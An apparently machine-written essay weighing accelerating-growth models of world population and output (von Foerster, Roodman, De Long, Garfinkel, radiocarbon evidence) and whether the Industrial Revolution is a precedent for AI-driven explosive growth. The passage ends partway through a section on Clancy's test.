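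For about twenty years, the equation predicted total population well even though it was wrong about growth. Population had risen above the curve in the 1960s, and the curve didn't catch up until the 1990s. In the 1970s and 1980s, the equation was still more accurate than many professional projections, according to IBTimes UK. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought it sound long after its mechanism had failed. Willms later added the figures up to 2010, found that they no longer supported the model, and proposed curves that level off instead.

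Joel Cohen, a mathematician and biologist quoted in the 24ur article, says von Foerster's picture was correct just when it stopped being correct. Nobody could have known this in 1960, when growth was still speeding up. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut von Foerster's article recommended.

### Two readings of the break

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted curves of the same family to both population and economic indices. Both fits put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They also found wobbles around the curve that become more frequent as the date approaches.

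They took the infinity as a sign that the system must change its behaviour, and did not expect anything to become infinite. In physics, an infinity in an equation usually means that the equation leaves out a factor that has become too important to ignore. They thought it quite possible that humanity had already entered the transition.

It is sensible to read an impossible prediction as a sign that the regime will change, but this discards nearly all of the forecast. The economy could level off, collapse or grow tenfold in a decade, and any of these would count as a change of regime. For population, the change turned out to be slower growth.

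Scott Alexander's blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* plots how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. The doubling times fall along a fairly straight line pointing to a singularity in the early 21st century, but they stop falling around 1960. Alexander attributes this to population. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke in the twentieth century because people began to have fewer children than they could afford.

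Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but, Alexander writes, "tractors can't invent things." If AI systems could do research, money would again buy researchers, and accelerating growth might resume. Alexander calls the post very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

He overstates how steady the line was when he says that an Egyptian or a Roman with modern methods would also have predicted the early 21st century. In Roodman's series, world output grew by about 0.14% a year between 500 and 200 BCE and by 0.06% a year over the next two centuries. Even a Roman who knew that B was 0.55 would have predicted about 940 CE from the first figure and about 3000 CE from the second. The year 1960 is also a little early for the break, since population growth kept rising for most of that decade.

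The explanation for the acceleration matters more than the exact year. If growth accelerated because higher output led to a larger population, the curve should hold only as long as that link does. This would explain why the curve failed after the 1960s. It would also make the curve's earlier success weak evidence about an economy in which people have smaller families as they get richer.

### Roodman's curve with chance built in

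The most careful fit of a single curve is Roodman's. He dated his paper June 2020 but posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. His preferred version uses 35 estimates of gross world product, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each in 1990 prices) to $73.6 trillion.

Many earlier curve-fitters drew a smooth line through the data and treated each gap between line and data as a separate error. History doesn't work like that. A plague that kills many people leaves a smaller economy, and under the growth law a smaller economy also grows more slowly, so the damage carries forward. An early invention of the wheel would do the opposite. Roodman therefore puts the randomness inside the growth process:

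dy = (s × y^(1+B) + δ × y) dt + σ × y^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is the accelerating growth law. In the second, δ is the constant rate at which people lose knowledge and equipment. The last term adds a tiny random step, dW, at every instant, and σ sets how large the steps are.

Building in noise this way also handles the uneven spacing of the observations. The first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine, so an error of fixed size for each observation makes no sense. Instead, the random steps accumulate over the length of each gap. When Roodman tried the method on simulated histories with a known exponent, its estimates of B scattered by about 0.05, compared with 0.136 for an older method that the economist Michael Kremer had applied to population data in 1993.

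Roodman also hoped that chance would soften the paradox by making infinite output possible but not certain. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE do vary enormously. In one set of twenty, one takes off by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. But in projections from 2019, infinite output is almost certain. The estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047 (standard error eight years), and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

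The probability of 10^-69 mostly reflects which outcomes the equation allows. An economy in this model cannot level off or settle into steady growth. Below a certain size, which Roodman estimates very roughly at $69 million a year, decay outweighs growth and the economy tends to shrink away. Above that size it tends to explode. To avoid the explosion from here, the world economy would have to shrink about a million-fold through bad luck, and 10^-69 is the chance of that. It is not evidence about whether growth will stay at 3%.

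The forecast date depends more on the handling of recent data than on errors in the ancient figures. Scaling the early estimates to either end of their stated uncertainty only moves the median between 2043 and 2050. Using annual figures after 1950, instead of one per decade, moves it 26 years, from 2047 to 2073, and lowers B to 0.43. Roodman mildly prefers the ten-yearly data, which is reasonable because annual figures may mix short-term fluctuations into the trend.

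### The test since 1960

A date of 2047 implies a growth rate for 2019. The gap is 28 years, so with B = 0.55 the formula gives g = 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%. Putting Roodman's estimates of s and B directly into the growth law gives about 7%, with the small difference due to the noise. World product grew by 2.9% in 2019, so the forecast starts from an economy growing more than twice as fast as the real one.

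The same calculation works for each decade since 1950.

| Period | Actual average growth | Growth under the fitted law, start to end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 1.7% to 2.2% |
| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 2.8% to 3.5% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 3.5% to 4.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% to 4.9% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 4.9% to 6.0% |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 6.0% to 7.1% |

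Growth was much faster than the law implies during the postwar boom, but it has been slower since about 1980, and the gap has widened. As with population, the early lead made this hard to see for a while, because the level of output stayed close to the curve even as its growth rate fell instead of rising. A forecaster in 1965 who put that decade's 5% growth into the formula would have expected infinite output around 2001.

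These comparisons use a curve already fitted to the recent figures. An out-of-sample test is stricter because it compares a model with data not used to fit it. Roodman ran one by fitting the model only to the data before each observation, then finding where that observation fell among the simulated outcomes. With data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the early Industrial Revolution. The four values since 1990 were all low in the simulated range.

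If the model were right, high and low results would occur in random order. Instead, three very high results came in a row, and a run of low ones followed a few decades later, which suggests that the equation leaves something out. Roodman takes the first run as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This counts against the view that the Industrial Revolution was only a small deviation from a long curve, even though it looks like one on his charts.

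Modern economic growth has also been much less volatile than the model implies. By 2019, the fitted noise implies that annual growth would typically differ from its expected value by about ten percentage points. Actual annual growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950.

The date when the curve reaches infinity keeps moving later. Roodman's median estimate was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data moved it back by 16 years. For population, the date moved from 2027 in the 1960 article to 2052 in Johansen and Sornette's, and then to 2175 when Roodman fitted his model to population. The population estimates are based on different data and methods, so the sequence is only suggestive, but growth slower than the curve requires would produce this pattern.

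### Income per person and collapse

This kind of equation suits total output best. Roodman also fitted the model to world output per person and to output per person in France, which he used as a stand-in for the richest economies of each period. In both cases, the median simulated history starts in 10,000 BCE and reaches infinite output per person by 6600 BCE.

Average income barely moved for thousands of years and then shot up within about two centuries. A curve fitted to average income needs a high exponent to match this sudden rise (1.7 for the world and 0.95 for France), and with an exponent that high, a modest run of early good luck is enough to set off explosive growth in the Stone Age. Total output looks smoother because population growth was speeding up long before income growth did. The single curve for total output therefore joins two processes, population growth followed by income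 growth, and the equation doesn't explain the shift from one to the other.

Roodman grants that the model is less suited to these series of output per person, since a society reinvests its total output. The objection is fair, but it means we can learn little from the model about output per person, which is the basis for forecasting steady growth in rich countries.

He also built a more detailed model of the economy, with several inputs (technology, capital, population and education) that feed one another. He simulated it with plausible settings rather than fitting it to historical data, and it too stagnates for a long time and then explodes. In one variant he added natural resources, which production uses up and which renew by 0.1% a year.

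With this small change to the assumptions, the model predicts an eventual collapse instead of an explosion. The slow build-up of resources helps for a long time and brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Output then rises so fast that resources are depleted much faster than they renew, and production falls to almost nothing.

Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because the people in it never adapt. As disaster approaches, they keep investing the same shares of output and damaging resources at the same rate, whereas real people might switch to cleaner energy or protect their water. But the simulation shows that an accelerating model need not end in infinite output, so the common objection that infinite output is absurd is not a reason to reject every such model.

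### Instability, a broken loop or a peak

Roodman does not believe the 2047 date. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and thinks it could shoot upward, plunge or both. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI. He also points out that earlier slowdowns ended. In his series, for example, world output was flat at $88 billion from 200 to 500 CE.

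This reading is much easier to defend than the date, but the data support less of it than they appear to. A collapse has almost no chance of happening under the fitted model. That possibility comes from the resource simulation and Roodman's general knowledge of the world, both of which could be right whatever the exponent is. The historical fit itself supports only the narrower claim that, over many centuries, larger economies tended to grow faster.

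Davidson studied the model closely for his own work on explosive growth and came to trust it less, partly because of the growth rate it starts from. When he forced it to start from 3.5%, close to the recent world average, the median date for growth of 30% a year moved from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2%, the rate in the richest countries, moved the date to 2110 or later. He doesn't claim that these versions are better, since the recent past may have been unusually slow, but he would give them more weight than the original for the next few decades.

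His other main reason, which is more fundamental, is that the curve describes a world in which more output leads to more people, and that link broke in the richest countries around 1880. Advanced AI might restore the loop if output pays for machines that do the work of people. But the model assumes that the loop is already running, so it cannot predict when AI will restart it. A forecaster has to predict when such AI will arrive before asking whether the old curve applies.

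That seems to me the decisive objection to any date from this family of models.

 It leaves the idea of another acceleration standing, but makes it depend on what AI can do.

Growth rates may have already peaked. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, and over those doublings its growth rate fell from 5.0% a year to 3.6%. Under the accelerating law, the growth rate should have more than tripled. Growth cannot continue forever in a finite world, so its rate must peak at some point, and the 1960s are the best candidate so far. Some of the gains behind that decade's growth are also hard to repeat. Electric motors, for instance, already turn around 90% of their energy into useful work, so engineers cannot double their efficiency again.

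Some people make the stronger claim that growth had never before fallen across three doublings of output. Roodman's series arguably contains a precedent. World output grew by about 0.07% a year around 2000 BCE and by about 0.05% around 600 CE, when the economy was nearly eight times larger, and growth later recovered. Those ancient rates are very rough, so they are weak evidence both for a precedent and for the claim that there was none. The modern decline has also been uneven, with faster growth after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s.

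A peak in growth fits the past sixty years better than Roodman's curve does. But a forecast based on that peak has the same weakness as the curve: it assumes that the forces behind the recent trend will persist. More than half of the fall in growth since the 1960s came from slower population growth. If machines could do the work that a faster-growing population would have done, that part of the slowdown would no longer hold the economy back.

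Even then, the historical exponent would not bring explosive growth quickly. Suppose AI restored the old loop at its old strength, with B = 0.55 and the world economy growing at 3%. For growth to reach 30% a year, 1/g would have to fall from 33 years to about 3. It would fall by 0.55 each year, so this would take some 55 years. A forecast of explosive growth within a decade or two needs a much stronger loop than the historical one, or a sudden jump at the start. Support for either has to come from evidence about the machines, such as how fast they can be built and how much research they can do.

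## What the records before 1800 can show

Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve both rely on figures for world output before 1800, which economists reconstructed from guesses about population. Researchers agree that growth sped up enormously around the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years, as a smooth curve requires, or jumped from a slow pace to a fast one.

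### From population guesses to dollars

Most long-run forecasters get their early numbers, directly or indirectly, from a list of world populations that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The list has only three figures for dates before 10,000 BCE: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.3 million in 25,000 BCE. Kremer took all three from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. For later dates he relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978).

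De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, took Kremer's list and attached an average income to each date. He had noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when people were richer. An extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed the same relation held before 1820 and used it to estimate income from population growth. In an alternative series, he held income at $115, close to what people need to survive, until 1500.

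The choice between the two series makes little difference before 1800. Income per person in De Long's preferred series only doubles between 10,000 BCE and 1800, from $93 to $195, while population rises 225-fold. A curve fitted to his early output figures therefore mostly reflects guesses about population.

The figures after 1800 depend more on another of De Long's choices. He estimated that three-quarters of modern spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income since then by four. World output grew 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this adjustment and 59-fold without it, a difference of two doublings. De Long reprinted the estimates in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), with a note that they needed updating because his thinking had changed.

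### How McEvedy and Jones made their figures

Ancient China and Rome took censuses, as Roodman points out in an essay for Open Philanthropy. There is very little such evidence for most other ancient places. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones nevertheless arrived at a population figure for nearly every country. For Burma, they cited a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet gave figures back to 400 BCE. For Poland before the fourteenth century, they admitted to having "nothing more than general ideas" about population density.

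McEvedy and Jones often estimated past populations by starting from the earliest census and working backward. They also gave similar places identical growth rates, so 35% of countries have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. In their estimates, Austria gains exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. They were open about these methods and jokingly admitted that they occasionally made figures up.

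They also put the world population in 1 CE about 100 million below the accepted figure for 1000 CE, and argued that this fit the exponentially rising curve that, they said, everyone agreed on. Guinnane quotes the demographers Caldwell and Schindlmayr, who call this a "dangerous circularity".

If a curve fitted to the atlas shows that population grew exponentially from the year 1 to 1000, McEvedy and Jones may have introduced that pattern themselves. De Long's conversion adds a second circularity. He infers income from population growth, so his income figure rises whenever population growth speeds up. Finding in his series that population grew faster when people were richer would therefore only reproduce the assumption in his formula.

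Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are accurate, because later compilers copied earlier ones. De Long warned that the close match between population estimates did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same". *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supporting document for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies only two long-run estimates of world growth that come close to best practice, De Long's and the economic historian Angus Maddison's. But Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. According to Guinnane, he changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

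People still find detailed and conflicting patterns in compilations like these. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) finds no stagnation anywhere in the record. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) plots 206 population figures over the same 12,000 years and finds periods of exponential growth separated by flat ones. It also finds that growth became about 4.5 times faster after 5500 BCE.

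### What one wrong number can do

De Long's population column, taken at face value, implies these growth rates:

| Period | Population, start to end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 million | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 million | 0.058% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 170 to 265 million | 0.044% | 1,600 years |
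| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 million | 0.094% | 730 years |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 million | 0.25% | 280 years |

Growth accelerates sharply at the start of the record and again at the end. For more than six thousand years in between, it rises and falls without a clear trend. If output rose in line with population, Roodman's exponent of 0.55 implies that growth should have been about five times faster in 1000–1500 CE than in 5000–1000 BCE. In the table, it is 1.6 times faster. This is only weak evidence against the smooth curve, because McEvedy and Jones preferred steady growth and may have flattened the record.

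The early acceleration depends almost entirely on the figure for 5000 BCE. De Long mentions one author, Blaxter, who put the population around that date at about eight times the usual estimate. With 40 million people instead of 5 million, population growth slows rather than accelerates, from 0.046% a year in the five millennia before 5000 BCE to 0.029% in the five millennia after.

The year 1 matters just as much for any claim that growth sped up during the farming era. Here are the growth rates on either side of it if the true population was 1.5 times higher or lower than the standard figure:

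| Population in 1 CE | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth, 1 to 1500 CE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 times faster |
| 170 million (standard) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 times faster |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | slightly slower |

An error by a factor of 1.5 is modest for this period. Guinnane notes that even after decades of work, estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact range from 1.2 million to 6.1 million.

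### Garfinkel's case for a single step

In 2020 Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate had tended to rise with the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. He compared the standard population series with newer archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed. His summary, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, reports very little support for this pattern. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

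He also estimated the exponent B from population data up to 1700. The result lay roughly between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which corresponds to exponential growth. This test requires data that stop before the Industrial Revolution. If a population grew at one slow rate until 1700 and at one fast rate afterward, it would be larger during the period of faster growth, so a fit to the whole record would give a positive exponent even though the growth rate changed only once.

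Garfinkel concludes that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, but he thinks everyone is largely ignorant about growth before modern times. He leans towards a one-off transition for other reasons. One is that industrialisation began in Britain, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people and similar technology, made little progress. That would be surprising if growth depended mainly on the number of people having ideas.

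Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, pointed out that even with perfect figures, slow growth in total output could hide rapid progress in a small part of the economy. A striking improvement in manufacturing in the year 1300 would hardly have moved the total, because most of the economy was farming.

### Evidence from radiocarbon

Archaeologists can use radiocarbon dates to estimate population growth independently of McEvedy and Jones. People leave behind charcoal and bone, which laboratories can date from the decay of radioactive carbon, and larger populations leave more of both. Each date is uncertain, so researchers convert it into a spread of probabilities over calendar years and add up the spreads for a whole region. They then adjust for the greater loss of older material. The height of the resulting curve represents relative population size, and its slope on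 a logarithmic scale gives the growth rate.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by about 0.04% a year, doubling every 1,700 years. Published estimates for Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming, showed the same long-run rate. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, found the result compelling.

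Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew in number by about 0.04% a year without farming, about 130 times faster than Hanson's foragers, who doubled about every 224,000 years. This is awkward for any forecast that treats farming as a great acceleration. If the Wyoming and Colorado foragers were typical, growth sped up around the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and steadier. Growth can't have been this fast since much earlier than that, because tracing 0.04% annual growth back from a billion people in 1800 leaves only a handful alive 50,000 years ago.

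Zahid and colleagues found that their growth rate, estimated from radiocarbon, closely matched world population estimates by Goldewijk and colleagues, which do not use radiocarbon. They call the two methods completely independent. But Guinnane lists Goldewijk's database among the sources that draw on the atlas, so the check partly compares radiocarbon with the atlas's old guesses.

Other archaeologists do find a burst of growth when farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* combines radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among cemetery skeletons, which is higher where birth rates are higher. Both indicate major population growth when farming was introduced, followed by collapses across Europe. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes the same sequence and reports that most regions declined within a few hundred years of the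 first boom.

These findings may be compatible with equal long-run rates. *A model of long-term population growth* lists two patterns as established. The first is long, roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, whatever people lived on. The second is an extra spurt of growth when people adopted farming, after which births and deaths moved back towards balance over a few centuries. Averaged over 7,000 years, a spurt that doubles the population adds only 0.01 percentage points to the annual growth rate, and an eightfold rise adds 0.03. So farming could have greatly increased the population without permanently changing its growth rate, which in Hanson's terms would be a higher level rather than a new growth era.

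Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) offer some support for the accelerating view in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*. They found repeated waves of population growth in eight regions, lasting 365 years on average. Within a wave, growth first sped up as the population rose and then slowed as people competed for resources. They see the Industrial Revolution as another case of the same process, with fossil fuels added.

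However, the method makes this pattern hard to avoid. It smooths the data and then picks out stretches of uninterrupted growth. In a smooth series, such a stretch tends to begin and end with growth near zero, so growth has to rise and fall in between, whatever the cause. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* also finds growth cycles lasting centuries on all six inhabited continents, but they often coincide with changes in the sun's activity, which would suggest a shared climatic cause instead of a feedback from population size.

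Radiocarbon dates can also miss short booms and crashes in population. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) note in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* that most forager groups with directly recorded populations grew by 1–3% a year. At that pace, 100 people would become billions within 2,000 years, so fast growth must have alternated with crashes. To test whether radiocarbon could detect such cycles, they simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and built the usual curve. The curve showed only the long-run average.

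This problem is less serious for Hanson's comparison, which needs only a long-run average. But Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the average mainly follows how much food the environment provides. If so, it is weak evidence of how fast people were inventing things. In reply to Garfinkel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that when people change how they live, the amount of datable material each person leaves behind may also change. The method could therefore be least reliable around the adoption of farming, which is the transition forecasters most need it to measure.

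### The English records

England has much better sources than the world as a whole, and economists use them to estimate when sustained growth began. Their estimates depend on what they measure. According to 2022 slides by Bouscasse and colleagues, Stephen Broadberry and co-authors (2015) found that output per person had been growing since 1270.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) instead estimates productivity, meaning how much people produce from given amounts of land, labour and equipment. Wages can rise without any gain in productivity, as they did after the plague killed a large part of the population and left the survivors with more land each. After allowing for this effect, the paper finds no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600, then growth of 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

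Bouscasse and colleagues kept 1600 as the starting date across drafts, but lowered their estimate of early growth from 4% a decade in 2021 to 3% in 2023 and finally to 2%. Since the estimate changed by a factor of two for one of the best-documented countries in the world, growth rates for the whole world in 3000 BCE deserve very little confidence.

Productivity that is flat until 1600 and then grows looks more like a step than a long acceleration, but this is weaker evidence against the curve than it seems, because the curve also predicts very little productivity growth before 1600. If income stays near subsistence and land accounts for a third of output, productivity needs to rise by only 0.02% a year to support population growth of 0.06% a year. Over 350 years, that adds up to 7%, which would be hard to tell from zero in medieval wage records.

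The English estimates also show why the Industrial Revolution might look like more than one event. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land, and a smaller part to faster productivity growth. An economy that depends less on land can support more workers before each extra one starts to add less to output.

### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

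Christiano accepts that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but thinks discarding them removes evidence on both sides. The apparent speed-up after the year 1 goes, but so does some of the strongest evidence against a smooth curve, since growth in that period was slower than the curve implies. Christiano thinks people should then rely on what they thought likely beforehand, and that this favours continuous acceleration.

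Christiano argues that a model with several separate eras has more numbers to choose, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Suppose one sudden jump could have happened in any of the 100 centuries before 1 CE. Someone with no other information should give each century a 1% chance. If the jump then appears to fit one century well, the fit is less impressive because there were 100 centuries to choose from. A second jump and a separate growth rate for each era add many more possible combinations. He adds that the main reason anyone considers distinct eras is the traditional story of two revolutions, which is itself based on patchy evidence.

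He also argues that the data after 1500, which are better, do not show a step change in growth. In De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods, the growth rate of world output climbed fairly steadily over five centuries. It was about 0.3% a year in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 0.6% in the eighteenth, 0.7% in the first half of the nineteenth, 1.6% in the second half, 1.9% between 1900 and 1950, and 3.9% between 1950 and 2000.

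Garfinkel answers that a step would look gradual in world totals, since industry spread from country to country. He also thinks the early part of the climb owes much to a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. World population figures were still mostly guesses until about 1800. (As late as the 1970s, as he recalls, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%.)

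Garfinkel is right that these totals cannot rule out a step. But if a step can last five centuries and take almost any path, as his defence allows, it is very hard to distinguish from a smooth curve with a lot of noise, and it gives little basis for predicting what the next one would look like. Christiano's own account of how jumps arise is close to a compromise. In his account, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials, a small, fast-growing part of the economy goes unnoticed until it makes up a large share of the total.

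Roodman objected to how Garfinkel framed the test. Garfinkel had often defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to size, which means B = 1. Evidence against B = 1 does not rule out values between 0 and 1, and any value above 0 still gives superexponential growth. Roodman's estimate, 0.55, is just outside Garfinkel's range. Garfinkel agreed that whether B exceeds 0 is the more important question. His range does not settle that question, since 0.3 would fit about as well as 0.

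Roodman also objects that nobody can say which curve fits better without first specifying what errors to expect. Any curve fits any data if the gaps between them count as noise. For example, suppose someone fits a curve that levels off in 1950 to a population that keeps growing. Every gap after 1950 will have the same sign, which random errors would not produce. An explicit model of the errors lets a researcher detect this pattern and reject the curve.

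This is a fair criticism of Garfinkel's comparisons, some of which he made by looking at published graphs. But a model of random shocks to the economy doesn't fix the errors in the atlas, which come from people rounding, copying and smoothing. Roodman himself says the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal argument, and he grants that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

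### Arguments that need less history

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, considers what would follow if the accelerating curve were wrong. He thinks the likely replacement is a series of distinct eras, the latest much shorter and with much faster growth than the others. He would still see a good chance of explosive growth this century, because if growth has jumped to a new pace before, it could do so again. Garfinkel partly agrees. He says that two past jumps should put the odds of at least one more above 50%.

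Garfinkel's 50% estimate doesn't specify a date, and the chance of a jump this century depends on how one counts opportunities for a jump. Two jumps in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE average one every 60 centuries, or less than a 2% chance per century. Christiano would count doublings of output instead. By Hanson's figures, the economy has doubled about 26 times since 2 million BCE, or 13 times per jump. At 3% growth, it doubles about four times in a century, so the chance of a jump this century would be about 28%.

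Counting doublings seems more sensible if bigger economies generate more inventions, but Garfinkel could not confirm that idea in the data. The 28% also still depends on the early record. If foragers after the ice age grew as fast as early farmers, the adoption of farming no longer counts as a jump. With only one jump in 26 doublings, the odds fall to about 15%, unless the end of the ice age counts as a jump instead. Karnofsky concedes that his case would be somewhat weaker if growth sped up in steps rather than along a curve. It looks weaker than he concedes, since the odds now range from 2% to 28% and don't measure how big the jump would be.

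Davidson's ignorance argument is that nobody understands growth well enough to rule out another rise in its rate. This argument relies only on the acceleration of the last few centuries, which Garfinkel accepts, so new findings about the population in 5000 BCE could not overturn it.

The same ignorance means that growth could also fall. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggests that there may be a limited number of transformative innovations and that people found most of them in the past 200 years. Growth would then fall back towards zero, and the Industrial Revolution would be the steep part of an S-curve. The record before 1800 doesn't rule this out. Davidson's argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain that growth will stay at 2%, but it doesn't show that an acceleration is more likely than a slowdown.

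Even a small chance of acceleration can matter a great deal to someone making plans. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance to output doubling and a 1% chance to it growing a thousandfold, the average outcome is about twelve times today's output, and most of that comes from the unlikely case. Roodman says that giving his model any weight at all makes expected output infinite, but that result comes from his equation having no upper limit.

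Christiano thinks renewed acceleration is the single most likely path. Yet when he extrapolates from history to judge whether a takeoff will happen soon, his answer is "maybe, maybe not". He considers this a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and says its main effect is to make him look at what is happening in technology.

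## The Industrial Revolution and later technologies as precedents

The Industrial Revolution is the only great acceleration in economic growth that happened where people were already recording wages, prices and harvests. A forecaster who distrusts population figures for 5000 BCE can still argue from this one case.

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) sets out the argument for using this precedent before criticising it. British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then began to rise, averaging about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. The argument is that since growth has risen that much before, nobody should be sure it can't rise tenfold again.

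Income per person rose by about a third in 400 years at the early rate and almost doubled in 63 years at the later one. Another tenfold increase in the growth rate, from the 2% a year that is normal in rich countries to 20%, would double income in less than four years.

### Measuring the British acceleration

The 15-fold figure is sensitive to small errors because the early growth rate is so close to zero. If the true rate before 1652 was 0.03%, the speed-up was 34-fold, and if it was 0.14%, the speed-up was only about sevenfold. Medieval records aren't precise enough to distinguish between these rates. Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth before 1600, which would make the ratio undefined. Clark's description in *The Industrial Revolution* is safer. He says growth rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800.

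The size of the acceleration also depends on the starting date. According to Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), British growth rose fourfold over roughly 80 years, from about 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to about 2.4% in 1831–1873, its strongest period. The post uses these figures to argue that AI will also take a long time to change the economy. One source of delay was that a steel factory might have needed a railway nearby, and the railway needed people to agree on a gauge.

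Per-person figures leave out population growth. Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* describes the older view of the economic historians Deane and Cole, who found that output per head sped up even though Britain's population was growing faster than at any time before or since. Total output therefore accelerated more than output per head. Most forecasts of explosive growth are about total output, so Clancy's figures somewhat understate the precedent.

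### What past doubters got wrong

People often simply disbelieve forecasts of growth of 20% a year or more. According to Clancy, a common reply is that the same disbelief would have been wrong in the 1700s.

The best-informed doubters of that era were Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who founded much of modern economics. Smith thought a country would stop getting richer once it had all the capital its land and situation could employ. Malthus wrote that the power of population was "indefinitely greater than the power in the earth to produce subsistence" (quoted in the St. Louis Fed's *Fruit of the Boom*, 2026). Ricardo reasoned that a growing population would have to farm worse and worse land, so each extra worker would add less food, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest.

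Wrigley argued that the classical economists reasoned well about the economy they knew. Food, cloth, timber and most fuel came from the land, as did the fodder for the horses that did the heavy work. Coal then gave Britain energy that didn't have to be grown on land. The historical record also supported the economists' doubts about lasting growth. Mokyr (2018) estimates that an economy without lasting growth is a good description of about 97% of recorded history.

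Their mistake shows that a sound argument for a ceiling can fail when people find a way around the scarce input it relies on. This is a good reason to doubt that growth can never go far above 2%, but only a weak reason to doubt that it will stay below that level soon. If Smith had predicted when he published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 that British growth would not rise tenfold within 15 years, he would have been right. Moll and Imas make only this kind of near-term claim, since they expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags".

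The retort also relies only on cases where incredulity was wrong. People who disbelieved the dates Henry Adams and von Foerster gave for reaching infinity were right. A fair tally of how often incredulity is right would include these cases along with Ricardo's, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

Many experts now take the prospect of an economic transition driven by AI seriously. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announces a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates.

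### Clancy's test

Clancy responds to the retort by considering how unusual fast growth would have seemed to people at the time. Ten times the early British average is only 0.7% a year. He argues that single years of growth at ten times the average were relatively common when the Industrial Revolution began but are much rarer today.

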